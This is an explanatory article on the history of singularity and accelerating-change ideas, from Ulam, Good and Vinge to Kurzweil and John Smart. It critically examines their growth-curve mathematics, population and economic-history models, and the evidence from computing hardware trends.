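# Accelerating change and the technological singularity: the claims about intelligence, interdependence, immunity and human-machine intimacy

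## Where the claims come from

Accelerating change is the claim that technological and social change speeds up over time. The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Two American futurists have done much to turn these ideas into a general theory of history. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, holds that acceleration follows a law. John Smart adds that, as change speeds up, people and their machines together form systems that are more intelligent, more interdependent and harder to destroy. Both expect people and machines to grow closer. Critics reply that such forecasts rely on trends chosen because they accelerate.

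### From von Neumann to Smart

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. Ulam's memoir, *John von Neumann*, appeared a year later in the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin*. In it, Ulam recalled discussing the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they had before. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, so von Neumann's own words are lost, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

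In a 1965 article, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. His argument does not depend on that date, which passed without anyone building one.

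The roboticist Hans Moravec contributed a measured trend. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In articles from 1974 onwards, and then in his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec extended the trend back to machines older than the chip and forward to future machines. He described a future in which robots begin to evolve into new artificial species around 2030 to 2040.

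Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined these ideas in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Relying largely on the hardware trend, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that "wakes up" along with its users, an interface so close that its users count as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvements to human intellect.

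Unlike most people in this history, Vinge also described what we would see if his prediction failed. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most of their colleagues assumed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 might be up to ten billion times less powerful than a brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance curves (which track measures such as computations per dollar over time) would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further progress.

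In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil proposed the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, improve at an exponential or faster rate because their products speed up the next stage. In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", he forecast that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

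Smart was working on the same subject by then. According to Edge's *John Smart*, a short profile on a website of science essays, he started SingularityWatch.com in 1999 to study the accelerating pace of change across all disciplines. He later chaired a nonprofit, the Institute for Accelerating Change, and held a conference at Stanford in 2003. He is president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, which counts that conference as its own and gives 2003 as its founding year, so the two names appear to belong to one organisation. *Understanding the Singularity* (Chou, 2003), a listener's notes on a talk Smart gave at Stanford that May, dates the Institute to 2002. Smart's reasoning differs from Kurzweil's. He starts from biology and cosmology, and holds that complex systems combine unpredictable variation with a predictable kind of development, much as an embryo does.

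### Three meanings of "singularity"

Because so many people used the word "singularity", it came to have several meanings. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the discussion into three schools, which he called Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, associates the first with Kurzweil, the second with Vinge and the third with Good.

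In Yudkowsky's summary, acceleration means that technological change speeds up further change, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. A stronger version adds that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so people can use them to make forecasts.

The horizon is a claim about what people can know. Vinge explained why he chose the word "singularity" in notes for a *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), which he gave at one of Smart's conferences. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular property breaks down, though nothing need become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules profoundly change. He wrote that what lies beyond the technological singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", because minds greater than ours would be making the decisions.

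Good's explosion is a feedback loop: machines that improve machines, with each generation better at the job than the one before.

A person can hold any of these views and reject the other two. Von Neumann seems to have believed in acceleration without the loop. Vinge took Ulam's sentence to mean that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essential part of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. Anyone who believes in acceleration along smooth curves that permit forecasts also has some reason to doubt the horizon, a date after which forecasting stops working. Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*, expected technological change to become effectively instantaneous from a human point of view in some 20 to 140 years, but disagreed with those who thought later events must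 be incomprehensible to people now living.

The loop does not depend on a history of acceleration. If every other technology had stood still for a century and one laboratory then built a machine slightly better than its makers at designing machines, Good's argument would still apply in full. Muehlhauser (2012) defended the loop in roughly this spirit. He first set aside several other claims associated with the word "singularity", then argued for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow.

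Vinge's biological route shows how the horizon could exist without machines that redesign themselves or trends that speed up. If doctors found a way to raise human intellect once, by a large step, people before the change would still have trouble guessing what people after it would do.

These ideas are logically separate, but the writers mostly combined them. Vinge's 1993 paper has all three: accelerating progress as the central feature of the century, an intellectual runaway, and what he called an opaque wall across the future. Kurzweil's 2001 essay moves from exponential curves to machines that surpass people and then to a "rupture in the fabric of human history". The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes what he calls the singularity hypothesis as a loop that ends in a discontinuity. Machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate, and after that human fate depends largely on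 how people interact with artificial agents. Such a discontinuity would change what is at stake for people, but they might foresee much of it.

Smart's use of the term changed. In 2001 he defined the singularity by the speed of change. In the 2003 talk, according to Chou's record, he described the technological singularity as "effective machine consciousness", expected it around 2060, and called the hypothesis an amalgam of at least seven separate concepts, including discontinuity and unknowability. He was right that it is an amalgam, so evidence for one concept may not support the others. For instance, a long fall in the price of computing supports acceleration, but it does not show that a machine can usefully redesign itself or that we would be unable to understand the results.

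### The four claims and their wording

Smart's further claims concern sociotechnical systems, meaning people, institutions and technology treated as a single system. Eric Trist, Ken Bamforth and Fred Emery of the Tavistock Institute in London coined the term from their work with English coal miners in the 1940s and 1950s. They applied it to workplaces, where the machinery and the organisation of the work shape each other. An electricity grid is a larger example, which includes engineers, tariffs, regulators and the customers who depend on it as well as turbines and cables. Smart and his Foundation extend the idea to the whole planet. A system on that scale can become more intelligent even if the individual people in it do not, because all of the gain may come from the machines or the connections.

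The four claims are these:

- The systems that people and their technology form become more intelligent.
- The parts of these systems come to need one another more in order to function.
- These systems become better at detecting, resisting and recovering from harm, and each harm leaves them better prepared for the next.
- Machines come closer to the people who use them.

The first three claims are usually called intelligence, interdependence and immunity, and Smart's circle uses those words. Chou's notes on the 2003 talk include three slides on "system meta-properties" (properties of systems in general): interdependence, immunity and incompleteness. Chou recorded only the titles of those slides, so the notes show the vocabulary but not the reasoning. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *How ASF Benefits You* describes humanity as helping to develop "increasingly intelligent, interdependent,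 resilient, self-directing, and resource efficient" systems on a global scale. The foundation's home page lists "intelligence, immunity and interdependence (ethics)" as critical concepts for understanding networks.

The list has changed over time. Incompleteness dropped out, autonomy and efficiency came and went, and "resilient" sometimes appears in place of "immune". A resilient system returns to where it was, whereas an immune one, like a body after an infection, also resists the same harm better next time. Smart (2026) drew a similar distinction in an essay on living with AI, between resilience, or bouncing back, and hormesis, the ability to get stronger under stress.

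Intimacy, the natural short name for the fourth claim, has a different origin. The noun doesn't appear in Chou's notes or the Foundation's lists of properties. Vinge used the adjective in 1993, when he wrote that interfaces between computers and people "may become so intimate" that users would count as superhumanly intelligent. He also proposed "human/computer symbiosis" as a project for artists. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote about a merger of biological and nonbiological intelligence. Smart's 2003 timetable included a Symbiotic Age from 2020 to 2050, with people in a deeper symbiosis with their "semi-intelligent machines" by its last decade. By 2026 he was writing about a "symbiotic fusion with our learning machines", and he described personal AIs, the assistants that know a person's identity and answer to that person, as "the most intimate" kind.

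Symbiosis, merger and intimacy are different predictions. In symbiosis, two organisms remain separate and are useful to each other, while in a merger they become one. An interface could be intimate without either, since a device may sit against the skin all day and record its owner's habits without depending on the owner for anything or becoming part of a single mind.

### Predictions, explanations and value judgements

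All four claims are predictions or descriptions of a trend that the speaker expects to continue, and some carry conditions. *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004), the website of the Acceleration Studies Foundation's second conference, lists goals that include interdependence, resilience and "immunity from potential catastrophes". It describes these properties as statistically highly likely to emerge in future networks, "as long as we use caution and common sense". That condition is reasonable advice, but it weakens the prediction, because a defender could always blame a catastrophe on a lack of caution.

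In the same passage, the organisers also offered an explanation. They suggested that such properties may be a function of physical intelligence, so safety and ethics would grow with a system's capacity to think. Kurzweil's law is also an explanation, since it gives a reason for each stage of technology to arrive faster than the last. Another is what Smart calls STEM compression, the claim that leading systems use ever less space, time, energy and matter for each unit of computation. An explanation can be false even if the related prediction is true, and vice versa. Computing could keep getting cheaper for reasons unrelated to a universal law, and progress could slow even under a true law if something blocked its operation.

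The Acceleration Studies Foundation is franker about its explanations than its tone would suggest. Its home page lists processes that "appear to drive and stabilize" accelerating change, including STEM compression and evolutionary development. The Foundation describes these as processes "which science has yet to validate". In 2004 it had already called many of the field's models conflicting, controversial and "poorly testable, at present". These statements concern the proposed causes, and whether the trends themselves are real is a separate question that depends on data.

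The Foundation makes value judgements when it turns from what will happen to what people should want. *How ASF Benefits You* lists choices the Foundation prefers, such as connectivity, diversity, compassion and security, and others it would avoid, such as destabilisation and cultural homogenisation. No measurement could establish such a list, and the Foundation openly presents it as a preference. Elsewhere, the line between prediction and preference is less clear. In a 2006 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Dale Carrico quoted a passage in which Smart said "the essence of our individual and social choice" lies in speeding up the beneficial technologies and phasing them in without disruption. Carrico called the larger argument "absolutely antipolitical". In his view, Smart pictured order as forming by itself, like a crystal, and mentioned social struggle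 only in parenthetical examples.

The charge is somewhat harsh, since Smart did leave room for choice in that passage. It better fits the Foundation's gloss on interdependence. Whether the parts of a society need one another more than they used to is a question of fact, and the answer might be yes both in a trading bloc and in a colony that cannot feed itself without its ruler. By adding the word "ethics" in brackets, the Foundation presents greater interdependence as good without first asking on what terms the parts depend on one another.

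## Exponential, hyperbolic and levelling growth

Every forecast of a singularity from past trends assumes some curve, and only certain curves lead to a singular date. One equation covers the main cases:

dx/dt = c·x^p

Here x is the size of whatever is growing, such as a population or the world's economic output, and dx/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time. The constant c is positive, and the exponent p determines how strongly the gain depends on size. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, c·x^(p−1), which can behave in three ways:

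- If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as x gets larger. Growth never stops, but it is slower than exponential. With p = 0, x gains the same amount every year.
- If p equals 1, the growth rate is always c. This is exponential growth, and the doubling time is 0.69/c whether x is large or small.
- If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with size. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. This is hyperbolic growth.

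In the hyperbolic case, the growth rate at any moment is 1/((p−1)·T), where T is the time left until the quantity becomes infinite. The table shows four quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year.

| p | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 90 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.96 | 3.61 | never |
| 1 | 1.49 | 2.23 | 6.05 | never |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 2.78 | 100 | in year 100 |
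| 2 | 1.67 | 5.00 | – | in year 50 |

After 20 years, the largest of the four quantities is just 16% bigger than the smallest, though only two of them would become infinite in a finite time. With p = 2, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

An exponential has no such date, or any other special point. Something that doubles every ten years gains as much in each decade as it had at the decade's start. The position of the knee, where the curve seems to turn upwards on a graph, depends on the vertical scale. Extending the graph by fifty years and rescaling the vertical axis to fit moves the knee about fifty years to the right. To get a date from an exponential, forecasters therefore have to add a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain. If the threshold turns out to be a thousand times higher, the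 date will be about ten doublings later.

A quantity whose growth rate keeps rising does not necessarily become infinite at a finite date. In a double exponential, the growth rate grows exponentially, so the quantity eventually outgrows any ordinary exponential but is still finite at every date. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the economist David Roodman cites a 1988 model by Ronald Lee in which population and technology speed each other up in this way. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* compares curves that reach infinity at a finite date, and curves that do not, with the record of computer hardware. Over a long enough span, hardware improved faster than exponentially, but the data were not enough to determine which kind of curve it was following.

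### Growth with a ceiling

Most things that grow run into a limit. The standard equation for this is dx/dt = c·x·(1 − x/L), where L is the limit. While x is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The yearly gain is largest when x reaches half of L, and then it shrinks towards zero. This is called logistic growth, and its graph is an S-curve.

The next table follows something that starts at 1 and would double every year if it had no ceiling.

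| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

After five doublings, the curve with the lower ceiling is 3% below the exponential, and the curve with the higher ceiling is 0.3% below it. Ordinary measurement error would hide both gaps, so a good exponential fit to early data is no evidence against a ceiling and does not show how high one might be. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the levelling by only about 3.3 doublings.

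According to Chou, Smart ended his 2003 talk by asking the audience what they would measure to find out whether global computing was on an S-curve or a J-curve, which keeps turning upwards. The equations suggest plotting the percentage growth rate against size. The rate rises in hyperbolic growth, stays flat in exponential growth and falls on an S-curve. It can start to fall long before the total looks unusual, as a famous forecast of world population showed.

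### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* that gave a date for infinite population. They argued that crowding slows most species because individuals compete with one another. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards, and its growth rate may rise with its numbers. To test this they gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola:

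N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. In the growth equation this corresponds to p = 2.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. The formula typically differed from the population estimates by 7%. It gives an infinite population at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way. Friday the 13th was evidently chosen as a joke, but the formula did fit the estimates. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported the forecast's conditions, which included no nuclear war, a cooperative world society and an unlimited supply of food.

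The table compares the formula with actual population, rounded from United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years, world population was higher than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby published an article in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. The formula's figure overtook the actual population soon afterwards. For early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the actual population is about 8.3 billion.

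The formula's failure was visible in the population growth rate much earlier than in the total. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula required only 1.7% in 1968, but the required rate kept rising, passing the actual rate by the mid-1970s and reaching 14% by 2020. Total population stayed ahead of the formula until the 1990s only because of the lead it had already built up.

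The immediate cause of the failure was a fall in births. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to figures Roodman cites. One explanation, which he takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. *End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the failure to the formula's lack of any limit on resources. The formula does lack one, but that probably did not cause the failure, since births fell while living standards were rising in most of the world. According to the same page, a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, also fits reasonably well. If so, two thousand years of data could not fix the date to within seventy years, even if the type of curve was right.

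### Shrinking eras

A finite date can also come from a list of historical periods, each shorter than the last. Milestone charts, which raise separate problems of selection, rely on the same arithmetic. If the latest era lasted d years and every later one lasts a fraction r of the one before, the time remaining is

d·r + d·r² + d·r³ + … = d·r/(1−r)

For any r below 1, infinitely many eras fit into a finite time. Hyperbolic growth works the same way, with doublings as the eras.

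The table of ages in Smart's 2003 talk includes a Scientific Age from 1500 to 1770, an Industrial Age from 1770 to 1950 and an Information Age from 1950 to 2020. Smart then forecast 30 years for the Symbiotic Age and 10 for an Autonomy Age, which gives his date of about 2060. The Information Age lasts 70 years and the Industrial Age 180, a ratio of 0.39. If each later era lasted 0.4 times as long as the one before it, the remaining eras would take 47 years in total and end near 2067. With a ratio of 0.5, they would take 70 years and end in 2090. With a ratio of 0.67, which is that of the Industrial Age to the Scientific Age, they would end in 2160.

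The 30 and 10 years are forecasts, so they cannot be evidence for the pattern. Even the 70 years were partly a forecast in 2003, when the Information Age still had 17 years to run. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to when that age ends, which is debatable. If it ended in 2010, it lasted 60 years, r is 0.33 and the limit is 2040. If it ends in 2030, it will have lasted 80 years, r is 0.44 and the limit is 2094, 54 years later.

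The older ages are at least in the past, but they do not shrink by a constant fraction. By the starting dates in Chou's notes, each age lasted between 0.04 and 0.67 times as long as the one before. The notes also record a second table, of "subcycles", which shrink by ten years each time, from 110 years to 10. Their length would reach zero after eleven steps, whereas a length multiplied by a constant fraction never would. Smart used both tables to arrive at 2060, although they follow different rules. He called the subcycles a "caricature", which suggests that he did not regard them as a measurement.

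A reader's comment on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* discusses a more cautious version of the argument. In this version, the economy doubles over the 20 years ending in 2025, then over 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, so the doublings converge around 2043. The quoted forecast allows that the sequence might begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075, because growth had been slowing for forty years. The arithmetic therefore gives the length of the final acceleration but not its starting date.

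### Hanson's growth modes

The long record could be a few long periods of steady exponential growth with jumps between them, rather than one continuous acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson tested this idea in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), using estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred version, which has three modes, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years once industry fully dominates.

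Hanson joined the growth modes by combining the old and new economies, x and y, as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is large, the faster economy takes over abruptly, as when farming competes with hunting for the same land. When a is near zero, the transition is slow and the two economies help each other. He found a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry, which makes the industrial revolution the more gradual of the two changes.

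This model had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favours the modes, because they use eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola needs at most three. Hanson also argued that modes should be few because fast-growing activities inside an economy nearly always slow down as the economy's overall size limits them. Very rarely, one transforms the whole economy and raises the economy's growth rate to its own.

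He then asked what a further mode would look like. Each mode so far had grown more than a hundred times faster than the one before, so if the next jump were of similar size, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later version, Hanson (2000), he describes a doubling time of days, which he says the data only "weakly" suggest. The conclusion depends on two or three past jumps being a fair sample of future ones, and on a new mode being possible, which no fit to past data can show.

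Later data count against the model's account of the industrial mode. In 2000, world output was doubling about every 15 years, and Hanson attributed the gap between that and the model's 6.3 years to a slow transition still under way. Growth should therefore have sped up, but on Roodman's figures the next doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. A new growth mode could still arrive.

### Roodman's random histories

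Roodman, who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, went back to a single accelerating curve and added chance. In his model the growth rate of world output, y, is

s·y^B + δ + random shocks

The first term is the growth equation again, with B equal to p − 1. The second, δ, allows for wear and loss. The shocks occur at every moment and affect everything that follows, so a plague or an early invention can shift later history by centuries. Roodman could therefore run the model thousands of times and see which histories were likely. In one run that started in 10,000 BCE, growth became infinite by 3000 BCE. In others it was still finite in 5000 CE.

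He fitted the model to estimates that rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The best value of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This puts p at 1.55, well above 1, the value for exponential growth. In the fitted model, an infinite economy is practically certain, with a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years. Other choices of data gave medians of 2041 and 2060.

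Roodman does not expect infinite output. He notes that the model omits several things, including limits on energy and resources and people's ability to change how much they invest. When he added resources that economic activity depletes, output in one simulation shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than its recent history suggests and could surge or crash.

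Roodman's best argument is theoretical. Economists get steady growth from their standard models by assuming that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. If output feeds back into every input, growth stays steady only if p equals exactly 1, and nothing in the model keeps it there. Yet output per person in the United States has grown at an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and Roodman admits that no equally simple theory explains why growth has been so steady for two centuries. Because this steadiness is unexplained, it may not last, but it also gives reason to doubt a model in which steady growth should hardly ever occur.

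The model fits the past two centuries poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations based on earlier data, and since 1990 it has been unusually low. A hyperbola with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies annual growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026. Actual growth averaged 3.7% from 2000 to 2019 and has been nearer 3% in 2025 and 2026. Extending the data's end date from 2000 to 2019 moved Roodman's median forecast from 2031 to 2047. He posted the paper online again in May 2026, but its data still end in 2019.

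### How good are the early figures?

All these models need figures for periods when nobody was counting. Most of the population figures come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the atlas's pre-1500 entries are little more than guesses for most countries. One database that Roodman used puts the uncertainty at 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. With data this uncertain, we can learn little about prehistory from the difference between Hanson's 1.7% error and a hyperbola's 10%.

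Older population figures are even less reliable. Hanson replaced some earlier guesses with newer estimates, including one of half a million people around 750,000 BCE. Roodman checked the calculation behind that estimate and found that multiplying its inputs, an inhabited area and a population density, gives 9.65 million.

Early output figures rely on a further assumption as well as the population estimates. Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population between a few fixed dates before 1500. His series therefore shows average income falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although Europeans are thought to have become richer after the Black Death. For most of the period, the output series largely repeats the population series and gives little independent support.

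Roodman tested whether errors in the early data mattered. He raised and then lowered every figure in line with its uncertainty, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors that all run in the same direction would have little effect on the date. The test does not address the possibility that the scholars who made the estimates drew a smooth rise between a few pieces of evidence. If they did, a model fitted to their figures would partly recover their assumptions.

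Ben Garfinkel makes the broader objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. Supporters of the hyperbola can reply that any p above 1 implies a singularity at a finite date, so evidence against von Foerster's value near 2 would not rule out Roodman's 1.55. But this does not explain why nineteenth-century growth was so far above what Roodman's model predicted from earlier history. A single jump would explain it, and would also be consistent with growth over the last half-century, which has fallen far behind the long-term trend according to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*.

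## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

A forecaster who extends a curve needs a reason to think it will continue. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, offered one that he kept, with small changes, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Step by step, the argument is:

1. In any evolutionary process, the products of one stage help to make the next, so progress speeds up. Technology is such a process, and it continues the work of biological evolution.
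2. As a technology becomes more effective, people put more resources into it, and this speeds it up further.
3. Each particular technology follows an S-curve and reaches a limit, but another then takes over.
4. Information technologies therefore improve exponentially or faster.
5. With enough computation and the right software, machines will match human intelligence and then surpass it.

### The two dates

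Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, which means that judges who exchange messages with it cannot tell it from a person. He sometimes makes the stronger claim that an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on his ideas. This claim is stronger because a program could pass a conversation test without being able to run a laboratory.

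Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will come in 2045. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines it as a period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth would still be finite, and people would merge with their machines, partly through brain interfaces. In a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says the merger will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". By 2024 he was speaking of a millionfold increase.

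AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the arithmetic behind the billion. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. He also assumed that the world would by then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. One year's purchases would therefore provide 10²⁶ computations per second, roughly the capacity he assigns to all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy that much, and a trillion dollars would buy a billion times as much. The year 2045 is when projected hardware reaches a threshold that Kurzweil chose, and the calculation doesn't show why life should change beyond recognition at a billion rather than at a million or a trillion.

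### What the first two premises imply

The 2001 essay contains a small model of premise 1. In it, computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows at a rate proportional to V. So dW/dt = k·W, which is the growth equation with p = 1, and both quantities grow exponentially.

This result depends on V being exactly proportional to W. If twice the knowledge gave less than twice the computing power, p would be below 1 and growth would be slower than exponential. If it gave more than twice, growth would be hyperbolic. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But he has no separate measure of knowledge, so the computing data are the only evidence of whether p is near 1.

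For premise 2, Kurzweil assumes that spending on computing, N, grows exponentially and multiplies the rate at which knowledge, W, accumulates: dW/dt = k·N·W. Knowledge then grows as a double exponential. The essay's simplified formula mistakenly gives a different curve, whose growth rate rises by the same amount every year, but this does not affect the argument. The extra acceleration comes entirely from the assumed growth in spending. If spending levelled off, knowledge would return to ordinary exponential growth.

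Kurzweil also applies the first premise to technology as a whole. He says that the "paradigm-shift rate", the rate at which people adopt fundamentally new methods, doubles every decade. His forecast of 20,000 years of progress in this century follows if the rate reached at the end of each decade applies to the whole decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. A larger problem is that there is no unit for measuring a "year of progress". Anyone can check the price of a calculation, but his evidence for the doubling of the paradigm-shift rate is a chart of milestones whose selection critics dispute.

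### Five technologies on one curve

For his main evidence, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation. They belong to five technologies:

- electromechanical machines, like those that processed the 1890 United States census
- relay machines, which British codebreakers used in the Second World War
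- vacuum-tube computers, one of which predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS
- transistor computers, used in the first space launches
- integrated circuits, as in personal computers

Performance per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to these data:

computations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

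The table gives its values, with the doubling time that the formula implies at each date.

| Year | Computations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

Part of the claim has held up very well. *The Prophet*, a profile of Kurzweil in The New Republic, reports that computing power per dollar has multiplied 20 quadrillion times in 80 years. That is 54 doublings, or one every 18 months on average, and the growth continued through several complete changes of technology.

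The predicted acceleration did not happen. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay in an online newsletter, points out that Kurzweil's own later data put performance in 2023 two orders of magnitude below the forecast. Measured from the formula's value for 2000, performance doubled about 15 times in 23 years instead of the predicted 22 times. The doubling time lengthened to about 18 months when it should have fallen below a year.

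Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, thinks the double exponential came from poor curve fitting. For shrinking transistors, Luu says, Kurzweil added one data point from before the silicon era, which bent the fitted curve upwards in the future. Chip makers briefly beat their own targets around 2000, but engineers did not expect that to last.

### Moore's law and its limits

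Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components manufacturers could most cheaply put on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. Moore's law concerns only that number, not speed, the price of a calculation or intelligence, and no law of physics guarantees it. Randy Isaac of IBM, whom Kurzweil quotes, described it as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil thinks it is one instance of his more general law.

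Kurzweil got his yearly doubling by combining Moore's law with a second effect. Smaller transistors also switched faster, so twice as many of them at twice the speed gave four times the computation every two years. This depended on Dennard scaling: as transistors shrank, engineers could lower their voltage and run them faster without making the chip hotter. That stopped working around 2005, because very small transistors leak current even when they are switched off. The clock speed of personal computers had risen about a thousandfold since the 1970s, to nearly 4 gigahertz, but the fastest machines today reach only about 6 gigahertz. Luu recalls that people in the industry widely expected the scaling to end when Kurzweil was writing, and that even undergraduate courses covered it. Without the gain in speed, Moore's law gives a doubling only every two years, which explains most of the shortfall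 in 2023.

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide. Transistors are still shrinking, but more slowly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025, although the name is only a label and neighbouring transistors are still tens of nanometres apart. The number of transistors in the largest products also keeps rising, partly because manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon in one package. Computations per dollar depend more on the cost of each transistor, which has fallen much more slowly since the early 2010s.

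Specialised chips have made up part of the difference. In 2017 Nvidia released the V100, which used nearly the same manufacturing process as its P100 of the year before but added circuits that only multiply blocks of numbers, the main operation in neural networks. By Nvidia's figures, the V100's peak rate for such work with 16-bit numbers was 125 trillion operations per second, six times the P100's. The B200 of 2024 reached about 2,250 trillion, 18 times the V100's rate, but it uses three times as much power, and press estimates suggest that it costs at least three times as much. On those estimates, performance per dollar rose at most sixfold in seven years, which means it doubled every 2.7 years at best.

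The B200 can also work with 4-bit numbers, at four times its 16-bit speed. If a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, the doubling time is again about 18 months. Nvidia's Rubin chip, announced in January 2026, is rated at up to 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. A 4-bit number has only sixteen possible values, which is often enough for neural networks but not for most other programs. How well the trend has held up to 2026 therefore depends on what counts as a computation.

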